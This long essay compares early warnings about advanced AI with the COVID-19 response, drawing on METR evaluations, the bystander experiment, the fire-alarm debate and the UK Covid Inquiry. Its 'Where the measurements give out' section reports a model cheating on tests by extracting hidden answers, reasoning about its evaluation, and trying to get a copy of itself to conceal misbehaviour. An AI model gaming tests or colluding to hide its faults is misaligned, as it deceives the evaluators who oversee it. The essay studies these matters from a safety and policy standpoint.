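### Testing AI models before release

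Capability tests are the closest thing AI has to disease surveillance. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, and see what it can do. In one respect, this is better than anything doctors had in Wuhan. A test can show that a model can carry out a cyberattack before it does so, whereas the doctors could notice the virus only once people were ill.

Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks, however. METR first sets up access to the model and adjusts the software that lets it use tools, then runs it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. Staff then check the results for cheating and for runs that broke down. METR has too few people to test every important model. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it had not published figures for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

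Governments test models too. The letter that Burnham read from shows that Britain's AI Security Institute can get a warning to the top of government. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Departments of Commerce and Energy to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

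Laws on incident reporting mostly apply at a later stage. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

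These laws resemble the duty to report an unusual cluster of pneumonia, because something generally has to go wrong before a report is required. A company that finds its newest model far more capable than expected has not necessarily had an incident. California comes closest to covering that case, since it also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI has argued that AI companies should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, which suggests that existing laws don't already require this.

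### Where the measurements give out

METR's time horizon is the best-known early indicator in AI, but it is unreliable above 16 hours, about the level the best models have now reached. The method locates the horizon between the tasks a model completes and those it fails, so it needs both. In January METR's set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Once a model can do many of those, few tasks remain to show where its ability ends.

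Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Harder tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt tasks while being timed, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. METR would also have to find experienced programmers willing to spend a month on it.

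The human times are also uncertain. In March METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, objects that the people METR timed were few and drawn from its own network, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, since the trend is more robust than any one horizon. But someone who wanted to raise the alarm when a model's horizon passed, say, 40 hours could not reliably tell when it had.

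The worst case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

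METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion was probably right, but the evaluators reached it by extrapolating from older models and trusting the developer's figures, and independent tests are meant to make both unnecessary.

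A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Laboratory tests for the virus missed many infections, but the virus could not recognise a test and change its behaviour. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these behaviours were so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR added that it might be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them.

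By this reasoning, outside tests can hardly ever give good news, because misbehaviour is a bad sign and good behaviour might be a worse one. METR responds that distinguishing between the two explanations for good behaviour requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testing a finished model before release does not provide.

Even an accurate horizon covers only some kinds of work. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A general alarm based on one number could therefore be badly wrong for most of the economy, though these weaknesses offer little reassurance about cyberattacks, where AI is strong. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting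 harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more creative tests but said that much more work was needed.

### Evidence inside the companies

Every hospital with a COVID-19 patient had the virus itself. Once the genome was public, a laboratory in Bangkok could test for the virus without asking anyone in Wuhan, and a government could not hide cases in neighbouring countries, even if it hid its own. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model once a company has released it, but until then the company decides who sees the model and what they may say about it.

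According to The Indian Express, METR's evidence for faster progress at Anthropic comes largely from three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR published on 5 November, about four months after the first of them finished training, which is long enough for the time horizon to double once.

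Outside reviewers can also correct what a company says about itself. Anthropic had set a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August the company reported that it did not believe it had reached this threshold, and invited METR to check. METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

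She may be right, though the published numbers are not precise enough to confirm it. METR's best estimate was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the doubling in speed. On a strict reading, AI alone would have raised speed to roughly 1.8 times the old level, just short of the threshold, but the true figure could be well above or below that threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR gave very little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Staff answered the polls quickly, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

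Much of the evidence that might resolve the question is in the passages Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and show competitors how to go faster. The second concern differs from the pandemic case, because publishing the virus's genome let laboratories make tests and vaccines without helping the virus spread, while publishing the method behind faster AI research could bring about what METR was warning about. Still, a company preparing to sell shares to the public has other reasons to control what outsiders read, and outsiders can't check why it removed each passage.

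OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public material, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. WHO was in a similar position in January 2020, when it needed China's consent to visit Wuhan. To end that dependence, the Independent Panel recommended that WHO be able to investigate at short notice in any country and publish what it found without asking the government first. No AI evaluator had comparable rights at Anthropic or OpenAI in these two cases.

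A local health official in Wuhan had nothing to gain from announcing an outbreak, but an AI company may attract investors and customers by announcing a powerful model. Outsiders therefore have to watch for exaggeration as well as concealment. The same company might be tempted to exaggerate what its models can do while playing down the danger.

### Who could declare an AI emergency

In 2020 only WHO's director-general could declare an international emergency, and had to consult a committee of experts first. No treaty gives anyone that job for AI. Evaluators can publish what they find, and a government institute can write to ministers. A company can announce that it has crossed a threshold it set for itself, but that commits only the company to the precautions it has promised. A president or prime minister could declare an AI emergency, but would have to decide at the time what counted as one.

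WHO's criteria would be an awkward starting point for AI because they are designed for events, such as an unusual cluster of disease or death, and are used to judge how serious an event is and whether it will spread. July's break-in at Hugging Face was an event, whereas the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was a trend. It was unexpected and may prove far more serious, but nobody was hurt and there were no cases to count. A committee that waited, as WHO did, until the balance of existing evidence supported declaring an emergency might never declare one over such a trend. But if it acted on every surprising benchmark score, people would soon stop paying attention to its warnings.

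Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, published *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* in Georgetown Security Studies Review while Biden's executive order was still in force. He pointed out that the order would help the government detect a dangerous model but left open how the government should respond. If the Department of Energy found that a new system could help develop weapons of mass destruction, officials would have to improvise a response. He also found it unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

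Wasil suggested an AI office based on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. The pandemic office advises the president directly, sorts out which agency does what, and holds drills. An AI version could rehearse specific emergencies. For example, a whistleblower might reveal that people can use a model already on the market to design a biological weapon, leaving the government a short time to act before the method becomes widely known. Wasil accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because scientists understand pathogens much better than frontier AI models, and AI could cause several quite different kinds of emergency.

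Drills would at least address the reason the Panel gave for February's inaction, that governments did not know how to respond. Yet WHO's committee had already told countries, when it recommended the declaration on 30 January, to detect cases early, isolate and treat patients, trace their contacts and promote social distancing. These measures had worked against other diseases, but most governments still did not use them in time. If an evaluator reported tomorrow that an unreleased model had become dangerous, governments would first have to agree on equivalent measures.

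## Public attention before a danger is visible

Ordinary people could have prepared for the virus in February 2020 without an agreed plan. A month's supply of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100, and the outbreak was in the news. Yet most people carried on as before until the end of the month or later. Something other than a lack of information must have held them back, and people who compare AI with the pandemic often explain the delay with a psychology experiment from 1968.

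### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then piped in what looked like smoke through a vent to see who would report it.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | Someone in 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students |

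If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Yet in five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even after it had filled the room, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the psychologists' description of the students who sat with actors. These students coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but nine of the ten kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

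There are two explanations, and they are easy to run together. The students may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look frightened. Or they may have seen two calm people and concluded that there was no fire. In a group where nobody is acting, both can happen at once. Each person feels uneasy, hides it, and glances at the others, who are hiding theirs too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, and students who had stayed put told them that they hadn't thought it was smoke. (They were right, as it happens.)

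The samples were tiny, but the differences are too large to be luck. A more serious limit is that the effect depends on the kind of emergency. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) reviewed the many studies that followed, which generally found that people help less when others are present. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* makes a stronger claim, that the effect disappears and can reverse in violent or dangerous emergencies. It also reports that when researchers studied security footage of public violence in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten.

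So people act together once they can see a danger, but hesitate while it is ambiguous. The danger from an epidemic is ambiguous while most countries have no cases, as is the danger from advanced AI while nobody has built it.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, applied the experiment to AI in an October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). He could not remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding that there was a fire. Smoke under a door is much better evidence of fire, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when an alarm rings. He concluded that an alarm mainly creates common knowledge. Because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, nobody looks foolish for leaving.

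He then argued that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for advanced AI. There would be warning signs, but people would always be able to dispute them. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people who had thought chess required general intelligence mostly learned that it didn't. AI's first impressive achievements will tend to be on tasks whose difficulty we had most overestimated, so a sceptic can explain each one away, often correctly.

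Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to sound the alarm. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people who made these breakthroughs could not foresee them, those who know less about the leading project have even less chance. He also thought AI researchers judged how far away AGI was by how hard their work felt with that year's tools, although the tools kept improving. At one conference he asked a panel who agreed that AGI was far away to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

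Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace. One group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task, gave even odds within 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that nobody had a real model behind their answer. He may have been too harsh. A reader pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of individual occupations, each harder than the last, and may have chosen a later final date to stay consistent.

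His main prediction has held up fairly well. People had suggested that AGI would be close once AI could play Go, pass a Turing test, make art or drive a car. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has now done these things, but most people didn't treat any of them as the signal. Even the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which was closer to a warning sign than any game of Go, didn't make Jerry Kaplan more worried about extinction.

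Another of Yudkowsky's predictions now looks wrong. He thought that even shortly before AGI arrived, when the signs were blatant, it would only just be acceptable to say that AGI might be ten years away. In 2026, well-known forecasters published dates for AGI in 2027, and the British prime minister told a committee that AI had reached a tipping point. Either advanced AI is very close, or people became willing to say that it might be sooner than Yudkowsky expected.

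### Who saw the smoke in February 2020

On 27 February 2020 the blogger Jacob Falkovich used the same experiment in Putanumonit's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020) to explain why so few people were preparing for the virus. He told readers that they most feared being seen to act before anyone had given them permission, so he gave them that permission. He had stocked up for a month, put off booking flights and sold 10% of his shares. Four days later, Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), on a blog popular with the same readers, referred people to his essay for the reasons to prepare.

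Falkovich belonged to the rationalists, a loose community interested in reasoning well and, largely because of Yudkowsky, in the dangers of AI. Some of them had begun preparing around the start of February. On 13 February the news site Vox ran an article that, by his account, mocked people in Silicon Valley for worrying. He wanted to show that his community had been right, so he probably describes everyone else unkindly. But share prices, a less partisan record, also suggest that most people became worried late. American shares hit a record high around the time WHO declared its emergency. They fell sharply only in the last week of February, after outbreaks had appeared in Italy and Iran, and were already down 7% that week when Falkovich posted his essay. That was more than three weeks after the declaration and about two weeks before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

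Many people looked to the market to judge whether there was danger, as the students had looked to one another. On 17 February Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obviously looming pandemic. Falkovich recalled that most people who answered thought prices should be falling, saw that they weren't, and trusted the prices over their own judgement. A reader in Australia later thanked Falkovich for the essay, having assumed until then that there was no reason to worry if investors were calm. Trusting the market is often sensible, because investors lose money when they are wrong, but it fails when investors are also waiting to see what other investors do.

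Embarrassment mattered too, at least to those who wrote about it. *A Letter of Concern* (The Natural Historian, 2020) describes several weeks of debating whether to email friends and family about the virus, before the events of one weekend prompted the email on 25 February. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2020) apologised to a friend who had emailed him on 4 February and whose parents both later caught the disease. He admitted that he had been too afraid of jeers to warn his friends adequately. People who write such things are unusually reflective, and we can learn little from them about the millions who gave the virus no thought, for whom the simpler explanation is that nothing around them had changed yet.

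The link to AI was there from the start. When Falkovich (2020) reposted the essay on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, the top-rated reply called the pandemic partly a test run for a real existential risk, one that could end humanity.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) doubted that people needed an alarm at all. She accepted that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious, but did not think fire alarms fixed this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed even though a real alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm sat waiting for instructions, and got up readily when someone in a vest told them to go. These videos, which Grace supplemented with tweets about ignored alarms, are weak evidence, but they are enough to show that people do not reliably leave when an alarm sounds.

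She suspected that when alarms do work, it is for more ordinary reasons: they wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in a school or dormitory they mean that someone in authority will be annoyed if you stay. The person who wrote the evacuation rule did so long before any fire, and so didn't risk looking frightened.

For larger dangers, Grace could hardly think of a moment when everyone agreed at once that it was time to act. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and others investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concern, and bans followed. Concern about the first experiments in recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, also began with a handful of scientists, and some of their colleagues opposed them to the end. With COVID-19, concern came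 in waves, and people judged one another for too much caution and for too little. Grace concluded that people usually come to act through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few individuals willing to be embarrassed early, though she did not claim that this works well.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that alarms may well be rare and that their rarity is the problem. Somebody has to pay to build a system that warns everyone at once, and nobody has done so for most dangers.

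WHO's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency on 30 January was a purpose-built alarm, public and worldwide, but most governments did not act on it. Grace's account explains this better than Yudkowsky's, since the declaration gave nobody the authority to make governments act. WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March fits Yudkowsky's account better, since the word had no legal force and many governments still acted at about that time. They were also watching Italy's outbreak, however, so it is hard to know how much the word influenced them.

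Grace's most practical suggestion was to set the trigger in advance, when nobody is frightened and people can promise to act with little embarrassment. AI companies have tried this, and the results so far support Yudkowsky's view. For Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research, people had agreed in advance what would count as a warning sign but still disagreed about whether they were seeing one.

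### Matt Shumer's essay

Six years after Falkovich told his readers it was acceptable to worry about Covid, Matt Shumer tried to do the same for AI. He told his own readers that they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He also said he had been giving friends a polite version of what he knew, because the honest version made him sound insane.

Shumer's evidence came mostly from his own job. He described asking an AI for an app, leaving for four hours, and returning to find that it had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience within one to five years. He thought most of them did not expect this because they had tried only an early or free version of a chatbot. He cited a week that month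 in which software companies lost $1 trillion in value as a sign that investors had begun to notice.

The essay spread fast. On the day Fortune published a shortened version, the technology talk show TBPN called the essay the current thing in tech and business and had Shumer on as a guest.

Shumer's advice is surprising after such an opening. People who took the virus seriously in February 2020 stocked up and avoided exposure. Shumer recommended paying $20 a month for the best AI models and spending an hour a day with them. He also advised saving money, avoiding new debt and rethinking career advice to one's children, but most of his advice was about getting ahead. He warned that this advantage would vanish once everybody had caught on. Each person who takes precautions in an epidemic makes others slightly safer, whereas Shumer was offering readers a head start over other people, so his analogy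 applies only to the pandemic's timing.

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank friendly to new technology, replied in Fortune nine days later. They agreed that AI could do complex work at great speed, but objected to nearly everything else. They said Shumer had described a future controlled by a few hundred researchers, then explained how he built whole apps from a few sentences, which anybody could do. They saw AI as a tool that empowers its users, such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and find the right specialists. They argued that opening with a pandemic that killed millions frightens people, whatever the writer intends, and that frightened people press legislators to restrict AI. They wanted laws protecting the right to use AI, a tax credit for training workers, and more freedom for parents to choose schools that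 teach it.

Chilson and Frazier were right about the opening, and Shumer later said that he had not meant to scare anyone. But they also accused him of urging people to be "preppers rather than creators", although he had told readers to build apps and write books with AI. A frightening comparison can also be accurate. More interestingly, Shumer thought most people were ignoring AI, while Chilson and Frazier thought many already feared it. Both could be true, because someone who has never used a recent model can still be afraid of what it will do.

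John Coogan, a host of TBPN, made a better argument against the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid*. He first objected that infections follow a logistic curve, which is true but doesn't help much, since logistic and exponential curves look alike early on. He also argued that it made sense to warn everyone about the virus because anyone could catch it at any time, whereas AI was arriving first in software. He used his friends outside the industry as examples. Patients would still want the surgeon to hold the knife, and parents would not soon leave their children with a humanoid robot. He expected bottlenecks in one sector after another, and time to adjust. A commenter on the piece joked that this was "reverse COVID", in which the people with the most face-to-face jobs have the least to worry about.

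This is a largely convincing reply to Shumer, who was writing about jobs, but it does not apply to other harms. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shut down its online services after the attack in November 2026, both retired bricklayers and retired programmers lost access.

Shumer also has a financial interest in AI. He runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool, and he invests in the field, so he gains if people believe that AI is powerful and that they must start using it now. In the same essay he invited readers to follow him on X for advice on which model to choose. He was open about his work, though, and the subscriptions he recommended were to other companies' products. Asking what a speaker would lose by being wrong is more useful than asking whether they have an interest. Falkovich had a kind of interest too, because he had sold shares, but he would have missed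 out on gains if the virus had faded. If Shumer's forecast fails, he will still have his company and will have gained many readers.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In February Shumer could present himself as an insider telling outsiders something they hadn't heard. This was harder by the autumn, because Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and a columnist at one of the world's best-known newspapers was warning of the danger.

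Friedman literally cried wolf, four times in a row. He argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19 both involved a failure of imagination, because officials had prepared for such events on paper but few had really pictured them. He would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than be eaten by one. In the fable, though, false alarms do more harm to the village than to the boy's reputation, because the villagers have stopped listening by the time a wolf comes.

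Friedman also said he would stop warning when the United States and China began defending critical infrastructure together, and would be relieved when they drew up a long-term plan to keep AI under control. Both conditions concern policy rather than AI itself. He gave no date by which the danger should have appeared, and no test result that would persuade him it didn't exist. This is not unreasonable in an argument for precautions, but it means that readers cannot use his column to find out whether he was right.

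Friedman's column and the other warnings of that autumn make the smoke-filled room a poor analogy for late 2026. The students in the experiment kept quiet, but in 2026 executives, forecasters, a prime minister and a leading columnist had all said publicly that they saw signs of danger, and most people still had not acted. Embarrassment cannot explain much of that inaction. Trump, on Friedman's account, fears a market crash, and companies that expect to profit from AI have a similar reason not to act. A fire alarm of the kind Yudkowsky describes would do little about either motive, since neither depends on what other people think.

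### Being dismissed and being right

Many of these warnings rely on a usually unstated inference. People who worried about the virus in February 2020 were mocked and turned out to be right, so perhaps the people now mocked for worrying about AI are right too.

Whether dismissal is evidence for a warning depends on how often people dismiss true warnings compared with false ones:

odds that it is true, given dismissal = odds beforehand × (share of true warnings dismissed ÷ share of false warnings dismissed)

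Dismissal of a warning is evidence that the warning is true only if people dismiss true warnings more often than false ones, which would be strange. If they dismiss both about equally often, dismissal isn't evidence either way. If they have any ability to tell the two apart, dismissal is slight evidence that the warning is false.

Dismissed warnings seem to come true more often than they do because people forget most of the false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hear 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. They dismiss 40 of the true warnings and 900 of the false ones, so about 4% of the dismissed warnings come true. Years later, they remember all 40 true warnings, because disasters followed, but only 30 of the 900 false ones. Of the 70 dismissed warnings they remember, about 57% were right. Anyone who reasons from memory will therefore take dismissal as a sign that a warning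 is true.

Some warnings that did not come true have since been forgotten. One of Falkovich's first readers doubted that the virus would keep growing because earlier scares, such as Ebola, had grown exponentially for a while and then levelled off. That doubt was reasonable given the evidence that week. In 1976 the US government vaccinated tens of millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Predictions about AI have also missed their dates. In MetaFilter's thread on Yudkowsky's essay (2017), a commenter complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive.

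Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said flight was decades away when it really was, and that anyone reading the newspapers of 1900 would have found excited futurists and sober scientists saying the same things they had said for years. He used this to show that confident scepticism is worth little, but it shows the same about confident alarm, unless the alarm comes with reasons that others can check. Grace made the point more playfully, arguing that if fear of shame suppresses caution in general, it also helps to explain why most people are relaxed about spiders, chemicals in paint, and the conspiracy theory that Democratic politicians drink children's blood.

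The experiment does support the more modest inference that people's calm is weak evidence of safety when they are calm only because others are. A hundred people who all judged the danger by the share price provide only one observation, that of investors who may have been copying one another. So a crowd's lack of concern should reassure us less than its size suggests. The same applies to alarm. A reader told Falkovich that the rationalists had not needed much courage to worry about the virus, because worrying was normal in their circle. Much of the alarm about AI comes from people who know one another, read the same forecasts and attend the same conferences in Berkeley, so their agreement also represents fewer independent observations than it appears to.

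Critics of apocalyptic warnings have a good case here. The New York Times essay that treats climate change, COVID-19 and AI as successive alarms objects that a trend line has become a prophecy, and Chilson and Frazier complain about the mood. Such warnings often explain in advance why people will reject them, saying that the listener cannot grasp exponentials, is afraid of looking silly, or has only tried the free version. Each explanation may be true of many people, but together they let the speaker treat any disagreement as a symptom of these failings. A sceptic like Kaplan, who knows the field and has given his reasons, deserves an answer to those reasons. However, the inclusion of COVID-19 in the list of alarms is awkward for the critics, because the disease killed millions of people.

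It is fairer to judge people who gave warnings by what they committed themselves to at the time. Falkovich did well by this standard. He gave figures for how fast cases were growing, recommended modest precautions that would do no harm if he was wrong, and wrote that events would show whether he was right within about two months. Some of his figures were shaky. He put the death rate at 20 times that of flu, and readers argued over whether evidence from a cruise ship made it nearer ten. But the outbreak he feared in the United States was unmistakable within weeks.

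Shumer also made at least one testable claim. He wrote that if AI could "even kind of" do a task today, it would almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. OpenAI's figures for research tasks of two to four hours provide a rough check. The share that its agents finished without help doubled between March and October but was still below half. That is far from near perfect, although research is harder than most of the office work he had in mind.

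## What delay cost in 2020

Acting early on a warning is only worthwhile if waiting does harm. The most detailed account of the harm done by waiting in 2020 comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which took evidence for years under Heather Hallett, a retired judge. It published its second report, more than 800 pages long, in November 2025. News coverage focused on the estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate is less certain than it sounded. Another of the Inquiry's findings got less attention but is more useful for applying the lesson elsewhere.

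### From February to the lockdown

Early in 2020, all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and a great many would die. It also became clear that Britain could not test people and trace their contacts on the scale of a pandemic. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett blames all four governments for doing too little in response and, like the Independent Panel, calls February a lost month. The Cabinet did not meet during half-term, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meeting of the government's emergency committee that month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

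Ministers had some excuses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites misleading assurances from the health department about how well prepared the country was, and a shortage of tests that hid how far the virus had spread. Nobody in office had experience of the measures they would need, such as distancing and quarantine. Epidemiologists call these non-pharmaceutical interventions because they use neither drugs nor vaccines. The UK government's *Chapter 8 non-pharmaceutical interventions* explains that Britain had included them in its pandemic plans since 2004 but had not needed them on a large scale in the 2009 flu pandemic.

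The scientific advice in early March varied in urgency. *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) record that on 5 March the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) saw no evidence that banning very large gatherings would reduce transmission, and expected school closures to achieve less than other options. Four days later, in a paper for the government's modelling group, Steven Riley, a professor at Imperial College London, urged ministers to give up slowing the epidemic and instead bring in intense controls such as a lockdown. Channel 4 News made the paper public that June in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020).

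A decision paper from shortly before 16 March, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gave ministers a choice between asking whole households to isolate at once and waiting one to three weeks. It proposed delaying two other measures by one to three weeks, when "the overall effect would probably be better". Officials were trying to time the measures for the peak. But later modelling indicates that infections were doubling about every three days, so waiting even one week meant facing about five times as many.

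By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times as many cases as previously thought, and that the epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records advice that day that household isolation and distancing for elderly and vulnerable people should start "soon". On 16 March the government advised but did not require people to isolate if they had symptoms, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a message, written after the following weekend, saying that London's local shopping areas had been busy and that many people were ignoring the advice. On the evening of 23 March, 27 million people watched Johnson announce a lockdown.

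### The case for earlier and milder measures

Hallett does not advocate lockdowns ("far from it"). She concluded that if the government had introduced the advisory measures of 16 March sooner, while there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter and could conceivably have been unnecessary. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported this finding, but most of the argument since has been about the figure of 23,000 deaths.

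One of her reasons, which does not depend on any model, is that earlier advice would have left time to find out whether it worked. Among people who caught the virus on 16 March, those admitted to hospital mostly arrived a week or more later, and those who died mostly did so in April. When Johnson announced the lockdown, ministers therefore could not yet know what a week of voluntary distancing had achieved, and they had waited too long to try a milder measure and see. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone in government first considered one.

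The autumn of 2020 provides a partial check on the argument about March, because the four UK governments then faced the same virus with better data and acted at different speeds. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, its cases rose more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week, during which cases rose by 25%. England tried weak measures and was back in lockdown on 5 November. In *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare*, Pagel reads the Inquiry as showing that Britain could have largely avoided the second wave. The four nations differ in other ways, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments, but they lend the argument some support.

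### How modellers move a lockdown

Nobody can rerun March 2020, so estimates of what an earlier lockdown would have done come from a model of the epidemic. In its simplest form,

new infections on day t = β(t) × I(t) × S(t)/N

where I is the number of infectious people, S/N is the share of the population that can still catch the virus, and β is the transmission rate, which falls when people keep apart. Modellers first look for the values of β that best reproduce the hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys that actually followed. They then move the fall in β to an earlier date. To bring every measure forward by a week, for example, they replace β(t) with β(t + 7) from the new starting date onwards. Finally they run the model again and count the deaths.

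The British figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021), by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College, including Neil Ferguson, who gave evidence to the Inquiry. The paper estimated that locking down a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The estimate of 25,600 had a range of 15,900 to 38,400, which means a reduction of between about a fifth and two thirds.

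The Inquiry's summary gave no such range and said that modelling had "established" the saving. In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, called this an overstatement in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, though it did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. The Inquiry had also described the 23,000 as the effect of moving the lockdown alone, but when the regulator checked with Ferguson, it learned that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March.

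The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definitive, but that the point about voluntary measures did not change the position, because Hallett had relied on all the evidence rather than one model. He is right that her finding does not depend on the model. But the size of the saving depends a good deal on which measures the modellers moved, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that infections double every three days with no measures, double every seven days under official advice and halve every fourteen days under lockdown. These rates are invented, and the total for the real dates is set at 100.

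| Advice begins | Lockdown begins | Total infections |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 23 March | 100 |
| No separate advice | 16 March | 45 |
| 9 March | 23 March | 42 |
| 9 March | 16 March | 20 |

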